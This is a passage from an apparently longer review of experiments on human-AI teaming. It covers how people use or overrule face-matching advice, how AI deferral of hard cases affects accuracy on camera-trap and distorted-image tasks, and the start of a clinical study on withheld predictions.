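If the 2021 participants were not trained officers, that might have made little difference to how well they matched faces. Mueller notes that passport officers are often no better at this than untrained people, although one German study found that they were better. It could matter more for trust. Salehi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who notice an AI's mistakes tend to overcorrect by rejecting its later recommendations, and that experts are especially prone to this. Officers also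 have experience with long queues, so they may be harsher than volunteers in judging a system that slows the line.

The largest difference may be the quality of the system. In the US government's tests, with more than 1,600 volunteers, face capture and face recognition each worked more than 99% of the time. There is less reason to defer when a system is that accurate, and moving its cases to a person could easily make decisions worse. The gain in sensitivity that Salehi and colleagues found may not carry over to such a system, but deferral would still take up officers' time.

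Their research centre has since started to address some of these limits. According to CAOE, its follow-up project is reworking the algorithms to match or exceed human performance and collecting data from crowdsourced participants and expert users. It also plans to run in-person tests at airports.

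## Face matching when the system answers every case

A system can answer every pair of faces, rather than deferring some, and let a person make the final decision on each. This could be more accurate than either the person or the system alone, because the person could accept the system's correct answers and catch its mistakes. In experiments, people improve with this kind of help, but on average they remain less accurate than the system alone. They reject many of its correct answers and miss many of its mistakes. Deferral could avoid the first problem on the pairs the system decides itself, because people don't review those answers.

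### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Carragher and Hancock cite typical error rates of 10–20% when people match unfamiliar faces in good photographs, and above 30% when the photographs are more like those in real use. Accuracy also varies widely between people. In one study they describe, passport officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%. An agency that sends its uncertain cases to an officer may therefore be relying on someone who is nearly always right or someone who does little better than chance.

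People also struggle when software chooses the faces they compare. In another study that Carragher and Hancock describe, a commercial system searched a database of millions of photographs and returned the eight most similar to a target. People picked the right face only 45% of the time when it was on the list, and correctly rejected the list 45% of the time when it wasn't. Passport staff who used this kind of software in their daily work also made errors on more than half of the lists. A similarity search gives people lookalikes to choose from, and a deferral policy that sends people the pairs a system can't separate may also give them lookalikes to compare.

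### Five experiments with a simulated system

Carragher and Hancock recruited people online and had each judge 84 pairs of faces alone. Half of the pairs were matches (two photographs of one person) and half were mismatches (photographs of two people). Participants then judged another 84 pairs with the computer's answer, "same" or "different", shown on the screen. A control group saw the word "offline" instead.

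The researchers based the system on a real face-recognition algorithm. That algorithm had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so they added errors to its answers. In most of the experiments, they put the errors on the pairs closest to the algorithm's cut-off between "same" and "different". The table shows average accuracy in the groups that received advice, each of 38 to 53 people.

| Experiment and type of system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
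|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: gives "same" or "different" | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 1b: also gives a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a: accurate, and people know how accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 2a: poor, and people know how poor | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 2b: accurate, but people don't know how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 2b: poor, but people don't know how poor | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
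| 3: errs on pairs that are easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 3: errs on pairs that are hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The accurate systems raised people's accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points, while the control groups barely changed. The aided groups still scored 7 to 14 points below the system they used.

Most of this shortfall came from participants overruling the system's correct answers. In the first experiment, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, so accepting every answer would have produced two errors. Participants made about 14 on average, at least 12 of which must have come from rejecting correct answers. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 97.6% of the time.

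The third experiment is the best test of whether people catch mistakes. One version of the system made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. If participants had done as well on those pairs as people do alone, and accepted the system's answer on every other pair, they would have been right on more than 99% of all pairs, but they were right on 82.9%. Their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system showed them a wrong answer, although it fell further on hard pairs.

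A system that was right only 54.8% of the time did no measurable harm, even when participants had heard only that it would be correct on "most" pairs. This suggests that people can roughly gauge how good a system is overall, though participants were much worse at telling which of its answers to believe.

The participants were members of the public who received a flat £2.50, so they had little reason to study each pair carefully. Border officers might take more care.

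### How a prior answer changes a judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing an answer beforehand affects people's own. In a paper survey, 376 volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the faces belonged to different people to "absolutely certain" that they belonged to the same person. Two groups also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. The labels carried no information, because each pair was labeled "same" for half of the volunteers in a group and "different" for the other half.

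Volunteers wrongly called mismatched faces a match 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person", 17% when it was labelled "different people" and 19% when it had no label. They recognised true matches 72% of the time with the "same person" label and 66% with the "different people" label. Discrimination (d′), the ability to tell matches from mismatches, was 1.24 with the "same person" label, 1.38 with the "different people" label and 1.39 with no label, and the margins of error overlapped. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels shifted people's cut-off for calling a pair a match but did not change their ability to tell faces apart, though the margins are too wide to rule out a modest loss in that ability.

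The labels moved the average rating by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and it made no difference whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human. Asked beforehand, 18% of the volunteers in the human-label group said they didn't trust a human to identify a person, while only 8% in the computer-label group said this about a computer. The two groups relied on the labels equally despite this difference in trust.

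Moving the cut-off is a sensible response to a label that is usually right. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1.7, about average for Carragher and Hancock's participants, and works with the 92.9% system, which is right on 13 pairs out of 14. When it answers "same", the odds are 13 to 1 that the faces match. If the person's errors are independent of the system's, signal detection theory gives the best shift in the cut-off as

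ln(13) / 1.7 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

towards "same", and as far the other way when the system answers "different". In Howard and colleagues' survey, the two labels were only about 0.2 standard deviations apart in their effect on the cut-off. Those volunteers had no evidence that the labels were accurate, so a small shift was reasonable for them, but someone with the 92.9% system should move much further.

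Even a person who made the full shift would be right on only 93.8% of pairs, less than one percentage point better than the system alone. With the 97.6% system, the gain would be about a tenth of a percentage point. An average person could therefore do only slightly better than these systems, however well they used the advice. The bare answer "same" looks identical whether the system is right or wrong, and someone who errs on a quarter of all pairs can rarely tell which it is.

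If a person is right 76% of the time and the system 97.6%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 25% of pairs. The system will be right in about 13 of every 14 disagreements, so a person who trusts their own eyes over the system will usually be wrong, although it probably won't feel like a mistake.

### When people change their answers

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) studied how people use advice by recording their answers before and after they saw it. The 129 participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They gave a first answer and said how confident they were in it, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

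Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. People gained most when they had the least time to look. Their accuracy rose from roughly 63% to 78% on pairs shown for two seconds, and from roughly 68% to 80% on pairs shown for ten. An earlier version of the experiment, which used an easier test, showed the same pattern, but the effects were too small to be statistically reliable.

Hua and colleagues found no reliable sign that time pressure also made people accept more of the system's mistakes. But the experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed an effect. Accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell by about 44% of its starting level at two seconds and by 31% at ten.

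Over the whole experiment, people changed 1,513 wrong answers to right ones after the system disagreed with them, and 138 right answers to wrong ones. When their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, people switched only about half the time. By a rough calculation from these figures, people overruled between five and nine of the system's correct answers for every system error they caught.

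One limitation is that the faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could compare the answer only with their memory. An officer with the traveller at the desk can look again. That might help officers catch mistakes, or it might give them more opportunities to talk themselves out of a correct answer.

### Showing advice only on disagreement or on request

People might use advice better if they saw less of it. Under conditional advice, the person answers first and the system shows its answer only when the two differ. Under on-demand advice, the person decides when to ask for the system's answer. In both cases, the person still judges every pair but doesn't see every answer from the system.

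Hua and colleagues didn't test either arrangement, but their data give some idea of what to expect. When participants changed an answer, they almost always moved towards the system's, so advice that agreed with them hardly ever changed a decision. Conditional advice would have shown them the system's answer on about a third of pairs. If they had responded to those disagreements as they did in the experiment, they would still have finished at about 79%.

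Whether or not the advice is conditional, a team can beat its system only if people catch more of the system's errors than the number of correct answers they overrule. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people overruled at least five correct answers for every error they caught, so conditional advice would have to greatly change how people handle disagreements. A rare alert might do this by making people stop and think, but they might also come to find it irritating, since it appears only when the system disagrees with them.

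A person who knows that the system stays silent when it agrees gets as much information from conditional advice as from ordinary advice. When a system defers a case, however, the person learns nothing from its silence about which answer is more likely. Conditional advice and deferral may look identical on an officer's screen, so officers would need to know which one the system is using.

On-demand advice depends on people knowing when they need help. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people called their first answer a guess on about 26% of pairs. If they had asked for advice only on those pairs, they would have achieved about 46% of the total gain in accuracy, assuming they responded to the advice in the same way. If they had also asked whenever they chose "probably", they would have received advice on 66% of pairs and achieved about 86% of the gain.

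The problem is people who are confidently wrong. When participants called their first answer "definitely" right, it was right only 74% of the time, which left about 900 errors. People who felt sure would have no reason to ask for advice on those pairs, and they seldom switched even when the system gave them the correct answer unprompted.

Researchers have had more success with fusion, in which a person and an algorithm judge each pair independently and a formula takes a weighted average of their judgements. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier work in which fusion was more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone. So people seem to have useful information that an algorithm lacks, but much of it gets lost when they decide for themselves how much weight to give the algorithm. But fusion doesn't save labour, because a person still has to look at every pair.

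### Difficult pairs and bad advice

People find it harder to recognise bad advice when the faces themselves are difficult. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* reports an experiment in which 320 people judged 30 pairs each. As in Hua and colleagues' experiment, they answered once before seeing the system's suggestion and once after. Half of them had a normal set of pairs and half had a hard set. Changes in accuracy between the first and final answers were as follows:

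| System's accuracy | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% to 80% | 58% to 65% |
| 50% | 69% to 66% | 55% to 56% |
| 5% | 64% to 61% | 54% to 38% |

A system that was almost always wrong lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points on the normal pairs and 16 on the hard ones. People with the normal pairs also rated the more accurate systems as more useful. Those with the hard pairs distinguished much less between good and bad systems, presumably because they had no firm answers of their own to compare with the suggestions.

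Each of these figures comes from only 20 people, whose scores varied widely, so the smaller changes could well be noise. The 16-point drop is less likely to be noise. But nobody would deploy a system that is wrong 95% of the time, so the result matters mainly for subsets of cases on which an otherwise good system fails.

The pairs a system defers could be such a subset. If the system passes its hardest pairs to an officer but still shows its best guesses, the officer sees the least reliable guesses on the pairs where the officer is least able to spot an error, which is a reason to withhold them. Withholding them is less urgent given the middle row of the table, where suggestions that were right half the time did little harm on the hard pairs. Guesses would be most harmful on pairs where the system is usually wrong, but a designer who could identify those pairs in advance would reverse the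 system's answers.

The same study also tested systems whose accuracy changed during the task. When the system's accuracy started at 95% and fell to 5%, people's final answers on normal pairs were four points less accurate than their first answers. The drop was one point when people were told that the system had changed, but not whether it had improved or worsened. The groups were small, so this difference is only suggestive, but it fits with an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, in which people who had seen only correct answers from the system came to rely on it more and then made more errors when it was wrong.

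### A system that made its own mistakes

Many of these studies planted the system's errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, instead showed participants the real answers, including mistakes, of FaceNet, a publicly available face-recognition model. They ran it on 200 pairs of male faces, half from a Glasgow database and half from an Arab one. It failed to process two pairs and was right on 92.9% of the rest.

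In the first of three experiments, 94 people judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. They had no advice in one block. In the other three, they believed they were working with three different systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. All the answers in fact came from FaceNet, so any difference between these three blocks had to come from what people had heard about the system.

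People improved most when they had no information about accuracy. This is odd, because a stated accuracy of 95% was close to the truth and should have encouraged them to accept more of the system's answers. Perhaps people start looking for mistakes when they see any figure below 100%. Carragher and Hancock found no reliable difference between people who knew their system's accuracy and people who didn't, so designers shouldn't expect much from disclosing or hiding the figure.

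The other two experiments varied the share of mismatches and the form of the advice. Changing the share of mismatches didn't affect overall performance but biased people's responses, an instance of the prevalence effect. Adding a similarity rating to the answer improved performance marginally and made people more certain, but it didn't help them reject wrong answers. According to Kokje and colleagues, Mueller's 2024 study of rare mismatches also found that similarity ratings didn't make people more accurate than plain answers did, though plain answers biased people more.

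In all three experiments, people often accepted FaceNet's wrong answers and, on average, did not beat FaceNet alone. The main result of the earlier studies therefore holds when the errors are real, which matters because planted errors might have been unusually hard or easy for people to spot.

### Which pairs to pass on

A deferral policy has to identify the pairs that the system will probably get wrong, and the similarity score is the obvious way to do it. The algorithm that Carragher and Hancock used turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and measures how closely two lists agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0.4 or more counts as a match, so the mismatches that the algorithm wrongly accepts are by definition the highest-scoring ones. But their scores may be too far above the cut-off for a policy that defers only borderline pairs, as with the masked impostors in the earlier example.

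In Carragher and Hancock's experiment 1b, people saw the system's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.5. The system's two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and every correct answer was further from the cut-off. Deferring everything from 0.45 to 0.55 would have sent only those two pairs to a person. Even if that person had guessed at random on both, joint accuracy would have averaged 98.8%. In the experiment, people who saw the system's answers and scores for all 84 pairs reached 86.6%.

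This shows that people may make poor use of a score that a simple rule could use perfectly. It isn't evidence that deferral works this well, because the researchers chose to put the errors there. In the face-matching study with normal and hard pairs, the researchers created errors by replacing a score of *s* with 1 − *s*, which turned a confident right answer into an equally confident wrong one. A policy based on the displayed score could not have found those errors.

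Real errors presumably fall somewhere in between. In Kokje and colleagues' study, 11 of FaceNet's 14 errors were on the Arab faces. A system with that pattern might do better if it deferred more readily on pairs from the group on which it is less accurate, provided that the reviewers are good at matching those faces. But many people are worse at matching faces of another ethnicity, so the reviewers might have the same weakness as the system.

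Deferral works best if the pairs that are hard for the system are easy for people. Carragher and Hancock compared the real algorithm's similarity scores with the accuracy of 383 people who had judged the same pairs unaided. For matches, the correlation was 0.56, so pairs with lower scores tended to be harder for people too. For mismatches, it was −0.27, so pairs with higher scores tended to be harder, but the link was much weaker. Squaring these correlations suggests that the score accounts for about 31% of the variation in people's accuracy on matches and 7% on mismatches.

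People and the algorithm find some of the same pairs difficult, but by no means all. Some pairs close to the algorithm's cut-off were easy for more than 90% of people, while more than half of people misjudged some pairs that the algorithm classified correctly by a wide margin. The first kind is ideal for deferral. If people review every pair, they will often overrule the system on the second kind, where it is most reliable.

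Whether deferral improves accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the system defers. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 92.9% accurate system, which makes six errors in 84 pairs, defers ten pairs to someone who gets 60% of them right. If those ten include all six errors, joint accuracy rises to 95.2%. If they include only two, it falls to 90.5%, because the person gets six of the ten right where the system would have got eight. With this reviewer, deferral helps only if more than four of the ten pairs are system errors, which is a demanding standard for a system that errs on one pair in 14.

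### Which people to choose

A more accurate reviewer can improve joint accuracy even when the system makes fewer errors. If the reviewer gets 90% of those ten pairs right, two system errors among them are enough. Passport officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%, so selecting reviewers could matter as much as refining the score.

It is less clear how to select people who review *every* answer. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, participants' unaided accuracy at matching faces didn't predict how much they gained from the system. Trust seems to matter more. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who trusted automation more, relative to their self-confidence, were more accurate with a system's help. Trust also grew with use, and nearly half of those who distrusted the system at first said afterwards that it had helped them.

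A reviewer who trusts an accurate system more will overrule fewer of its correct answers, but will probably also catch fewer of its mistakes. An agency would gain little by paying a reviewer who accepts nearly everything. Kokje and colleagues found that some individuals beat the AI, so a few people may be able to catch its mistakes without overruling many of its correct answers. However, each block in their first experiment had only 48 pairs, so a single answer could change a person's score on a block by about two percentage points. An agency would want to see the same people succeed again before relying on them as reviewers.

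Choosing officers is simpler when the system defers cases, because the officers have no answer from the system to accept or reject. An agency can therefore select them by their accuracy on the kind of face pairs the system would defer.

### What happens when the system gives no answer

These experiments show that when people review every answer from an accurate system, the final decisions can be many percentage points less accurate than the system's own. None of the experiments tested deferral, since people judged every pair. A deferring system would avoid much of that loss of accuracy by deciding most pairs itself, but nobody would catch its mistakes on those pairs.

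Carragher and Hancock's control groups saw "offline" on every pair in the second half of the task, and their accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of where it had started, so a missing answer doesn't seem to harm people's judgement in itself. But people learn nothing about the faces from "offline", whereas they learn from a deferral that the pair was difficult for the machine.

The closest example of a deferral is in an earlier face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann, which Carragher and Hancock describe. Its fictitious system labelled 60% of pairs correctly, 20% incorrectly and 20% as "unresolved". People were less accurate on the unresolved pairs than on the correctly labelled ones. The study didn't measure how well people did without the system, so the "unresolved" label may have made their judgement worse, or they may simply have lacked the help that a correct label provides.

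## Telling people that the AI has deferred an image

Someone who knows that an AI has deferred a case might take more care over it, or might assume it is hopeless and guess. The face-matching study with the "unresolved" label couldn't show which, because nobody judged the same faces without the label. Bondi and colleagues made that comparison with camera-trap photographs. People were 3.5 percentage points more accurate when told that the AI had deferred a photograph, and less accurate when shown the AI's prediction. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, made a similar comparison with pictures of everyday things and found that knowing about the deferral made no detectable difference.

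### The deferral interval

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label camera-trap pictures of African wildlife. About seven in ten pictures are empty, because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of AI models gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that an animal is more likely. The system defers a picture when its score falls between two cut-offs:

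defer when θ₁ ≤ score ≤ θ₂

Outside that interval, the AI's own answer is final. Bondi and colleagues chose the cut-offs by trying many pairs of values to find the pair with the highest joint accuracy within a limit on the deferral rate. They estimated joint accuracy from answers that volunteers had already given.

Unlike a plain confidence threshold, this rule takes people's accuracy into account when setting the interval. But it still selects pictures only by the AI's score, so the system treats two pictures with the same score alike, even if one shows an obvious zebra and the other a brown speck on the horizon.

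On the pictures used for tuning, an individual volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A perfect allocation, which gives each picture to whichever of the two gets it right, would reach 99.4%, failing only on the 0.6% that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.1% of pictures (0.039 × 0.028). The volunteers and the AI failed on the same pictures about five times as often as they would by chance, and this overlap limits what any deferral rule can achieve.

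Deferring more pictures would have raised the expected accuracy further, but Bondi and colleagues chose the 1% rate because it was still expected to be more accurate than either the AI or a person alone. In a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the system deferred 1,297, of which 603 contained animals. With so few deferrals, even a flawless reviewer would have raised the AI's accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

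### Four messages

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online, explained the task and the AI to them, and gave them ten practice pictures with the AI's help. The AI was right on nine of the ten. Each person then judged 80 pictures, all of which the AI had deferred, on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present".

Each picture came with no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the deferral message and the prediction. Every participant saw 20 pictures in each of these four conditions. The researchers used four random allocations, so the same picture could appear in different conditions for different participants. They did not tell participants that the AI had deferred all 80 pictures.

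*Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*, a set of slides by the study's lead author, Bondi-Kelly, gives the make-up of the sample. The AI had correctly found an animal in 20 pictures, missed an animal in 20, correctly called 20 empty and wrongly reported an animal in 20. It was therefore right on half of them, slightly below its accuracy on the full deferred set.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
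|---|---|---|
| Deferral hidden | 58.4% | 56.4% |
| Deferral shown | 61.9% | 58.9% |

The left-hand column gives accuracies from the paper, and the right-hand column is calculated from its averages. Telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4% across both columns. Showing them the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8% across both rows. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. All four figures are low, though, since random guessing would have given 50%.

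### Why a wrong prediction has more effect than a right one

People who saw only the AI's prediction were right on 41.9% of the pictures that the AI got wrong. With the other three messages, they averaged 50.6% on those pictures, which is no better than guessing. Compared with no message, the prediction alone lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the pictures the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on the pictures the AI got right.

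Bondi and colleagues explain this by the overlap between people's errors and the AI's. With no message, people's answers matched the AI's 69.6% of the time on pictures it got right and 44.9% on pictures it got wrong. Seeing a correct prediction could therefore change only about 30% of answers, while seeing a wrong one could change about 55%.

A rough calculation supports this. The gain of 5.1 points is about 17% of the answers that a right prediction could have changed, and the loss of 8.7 points is about 16% of those that a wrong one could have changed. So it seems that about one in six people who would have disagreed with the AI went along with it, whether it was right or wrong. The loss was larger because many more people would have disagreed with the wrong predictions.

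Pesenti and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, meaning that people's judgements move towards an answer they have already seen. Seeing the prediction increased agreement with the AI more when people were unsure, by 11.6 percentage points on low-confidence judgements compared with 4.5 on high-confidence ones.

People had just seen the AI get nine out of ten practice pictures right, which may also have encouraged them to follow it. Nobody warned them that its accuracy on the next 80 would be 50%.

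Whether showing the prediction does harm depends on how often it is right. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the deferred pictures, and the gains and losses above stay the same, showing its prediction alone changes people's accuracy by

5.1 × a − 8.7 × (1 − a) percentage points

This is positive when *a* is above about 63%. In the experiment *a* was 50%, and the formula gives a loss of 1.8 points, close to the actual 2.0. On the full set of deferred pictures, where *a* was 57.7%, the loss would be about 0.7 points. The balanced sample therefore probably exaggerates the harm the prediction would do in practice. A system that defers more freely would pass on more pictures it would have got right, and at some point its predictions could start to help.

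The explanation works less well for people who saw both messages. They did no worse than chance on the AI's errors, so knowing about the deferral seems to have protected them from its wrong predictions. But they were still three points less accurate overall than people who saw only that the AI had deferred. If wrong predictions didn't mislead them, most of this loss must have come from pictures the AI got right. They were told that the AI had deferred "but predicts" an answer, and perhaps some took that as a reason to doubt a correct prediction, though the experiment wasn't set up to test this.

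### Why knowing about the deferral might help

Bondi and colleagues think that people took the deferral as a sign that the picture was difficult, so they concentrated harder. This is plausible, but the researchers have no data on how long people spent on each picture and recommend that future studies collect it.

Alternatively, people may have become more willing to report an animal. In the Serengeti data, volunteers' mistakes tend to be on pictures that contain animals. If the participants were also biased towards answering "empty", learning that the AI had trouble with a picture could have made them suspect a hidden animal. Their accuracy would then rise even if they were no better at telling pictures with animals from empty ones. The paper reports accuracy but not d′, so its results can't rule this out.

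The design may also have inflated the effect. Participants saw the deferral message on half of the pictures, so they could have assumed that the other half were easier and taken less care over them. Some of the 3.5-point difference would then come from worse performance on the unlabelled pictures. This couldn't happen in a real system, where every picture that reaches the person has been deferred. Researchers could check by showing one group the message on every picture and another group no message at all.

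Even a small improvement would be useful here, because people were not much better than the AI on these pictures. When they didn't see the AI's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. If the same figures applied to the full deferred set, people would be right on about 59.6% of it, against 57.7% for the AI. That gain of about 1.9 points is very small for the time people would spend, and another three points would more than double it. Experienced Serengeti volunteers might do better than people who had just learned the task.

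### Other tasks and other people

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with different levels of expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures. Knowing about the deferral helped both experts, but the effects of the messages combined in slightly different ways. Two people are too few to tell us much about experts in general, or about how a doctor would respond to a withheld prediction.

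More recent data support the doubt about other datasets. Giacchetta and colleagues compared people's decisions with and without a model's output on two tasks. On emails that might be fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without the output and 76% with it. On distorted photographs of objects and animals, they were right about 77% of the time without the output and 85% with it.

The gain on the photographs may partly come from how the help was presented. People saw a list of likely categories rather than a single answer, so the right one might still be on the list when the model's first guess was wrong. The aided and unaided answers also came from two separate experiments, so some of the gain could be due to differences between the two groups of participants.

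The email results fit Bondi and colleagues' finding in one respect. A policy that revealed the model's output on the emails with the most uncertain classifications never did better than revealing nothing. A policy that estimated where the output would help people reached about 81% when allowed to reveal the output on up to 30% of emails. A threshold rule would defer the most uncertain cases, and showing people a prediction on those cases seems to be a poor default.

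### Deferring the images that people are good at

Hemmer and colleagues used 1,200 distorted photographs, similar to those in that comparison. Each belongs to one of 16 categories, such as airplane, bear or boat. The distortion makes the photographs hard for both people and AI to classify, but people need no special training for the task.

Their system followed the method of Raghu and colleagues, deferring a picture when a person seemed more likely than the AI to get it right. They call this "delegation." Unlike a rule that defers pictures when the AI's score falls within a set interval, this rule can let the AI decide on a picture that is hard for both people and the AI, and defer one that is hard only for the AI.

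Each of the 196 participants labelled 20 pictures and belonged to one of three groups. The first group received deferred pictures and knew that the AI was choosing which ones to pass to them. They also saw five extra pictures with a note that the AI had already labelled them. The second group received pictures from the same deferred set but heard nothing about the AI's role. The third group worked alone on pictures drawn at random from the whole test set.

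| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction with the task (1–5) | Self-efficacy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred pictures, told about the deferral | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred pictures, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random pictures | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The AI alone was right on 75.8% of the whole test set but only 60% of the deferred pictures. Dividing the pictures between the AI and the first group gave a joint accuracy of 80.0%. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the pictures. Deferral added about four percentage points to the AI's accuracy, roughly ten times the most it could have added for the camera-trap system.

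Hemmer and colleagues describe the 17-point gap between the first group and the third as an improvement in people's performance, but the two groups labelled different pictures. The system had picked out pictures for the first group that people were likely to get right, so that group would have scored higher even if deferral had no effect on how they worked. Testing whether deferral changed people's behaviour requires comparing the first group with the second, who labelled the same kind of pictures without knowing that an AI had chosen them. Those two groups differed by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

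Hemmer and colleagues expect that the results would have been worse if people had chosen which pictures to hand over to the AI. An earlier experiment by Gupta and colleagues gives some support for this. Teams of people and an AI did better than the AI alone, which was itself better than people alone, but only when the AI delegated to people and not when people delegated to the AI. People seemed to appreciate the AI's help and tried to follow the delegation strategy the researchers gave them, but they were bad at judging their own ability.

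### Self-efficacy

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. Hemmer and colleagues measured it by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "I am confident about my ability to do the task." They borrowed the idea from workplace research, which found that employees tend to perform better and be more satisfied when managers delegate work that suits their abilities. An AI that delegates well might have a similar effect.

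People who received deferred pictures reported higher self-efficacy, and it was equally high whether or not they knew about the AI's role. Their confidence must have come from the pictures, as Hemmer and colleagues also conclude, rather than from feeling chosen for the job.

They attribute the gains in both accuracy and satisfaction to self-efficacy. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that goes through an intermediate factor and the part that doesn't. After adjusting for things like age and attitude to algorithms, the first group labelled about 3.4 more of the 20 pictures correctly than the people working alone. Self-efficacy accounted for only about 0.5 of those pictures, but for nearly all of the difference in satisfaction.

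Even the half-picture is doubtful, because people answered the self-efficacy questions after they had finished the task. Someone who has just recognised 17 pictures out of 20 has good reason to feel capable. The analysis assumes that confidence improved performance, but the reverse could have produced the same data. To settle this, researchers would have to measure self-efficacy partway through the task, or raise it in some people without changing their pictures.

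The result for satisfaction is easier to accept, though it may mean little more than that people like tasks they are good at. One of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with their own performance. Everyone labelled the same number of pictures, 20, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would welcome a system that gave them more work. Someone who spent the day on the camera-trap system's deferred pictures, and could hardly do better than guessing, could well end up less confident and less satisfied than if they had seen a normal mix.

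### Does it matter whether people know?

Knowing about the deferral raised accuracy by 3.5 points for camera-trap pictures and by 0.8 points for the distorted photographs, a gain not reliably different from zero. The two results may not conflict, because the second study was too small to rule out an effect as large as the first. If its three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the 0.8 points is roughly four points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of three points to a gain of nearly five.

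If the difference is real, it might come from the contrast between labelled and unlabelled pictures. Bondi and colleagues' participants could shift effort from the unlabelled pictures to the labelled ones. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who knew about the deferral also knew that it applied to every picture they had to classify, so they had no other pictures to shift effort from.

The type of picture could matter too. A person who looks longer at a photograph of the savanna may find a gazelle in the distance. Looking longer at a photograph covered in noise may not help much, because most people either recognise the object quickly or not at all.

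People in the two studies may also have drawn different conclusions from the deferral. In the camera-trap study, the AI deferred an image when its score was in an unreliable range. In Hemmer and colleagues' study, the system deferred an image when it predicted that the person would do better than the AI, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. They suggest testing whether explaining why the AI delegates a case would make a difference. "The AI is unsure about this one" might make people look more carefully, while "people are usually good at these" might make them more confident or more careless.

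The choice of pictures made a much bigger difference in these experiments than any effect the message had. On the deferred distorted photographs, people who knew about the deferral were 24 points more accurate than the AI. The camera-trap participants were about two points more accurate than the AI after their results were reweighted to the full deferred set. A designer whose reviewers do little better than the AI could easily change the wording of the message, but would probably gain more by collecting data on which cases people get right and deferring those.

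## Clinicians who are told that a prediction is withheld

A clinical AI tool can make some predictions about a patient and withhold others, whereas an AI that sorts camera-trap pictures either makes its single prediction about a picture or leaves it to a person. In 2025, Jabbour and colleagues tested how 259 hospital clinicians respond when a tool withholds one of its predictions. Withholding wrong predictions prevented much of the harm from showing them, but the clinicians then missed more treatments than they did without AI.

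### Automation bias

The main reason to withhold doubtful predictions is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

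Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice, and an omission error by failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Withholding a wrong prediction prevents commission errors, since there is no advice to follow, but it does not prevent omission errors.

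### The experiment

All the patients in the study had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not keep the oxygen or carbon dioxide in their blood at safe levels. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease). They also chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. The researchers based the cases on 45 real patients, and at least four physicians reviewed each patient's medical record to establish the right answers.

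The participants were 191 physicians, 66 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and two others, with a median of five years in practice. Each judged nine patients in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, they had an AI tool that used chest X-rays and health records to score each condition from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the condition was probably present. The tool showed all of its scores to 125 randomly chosen participants and withheld some scores from the other 134.

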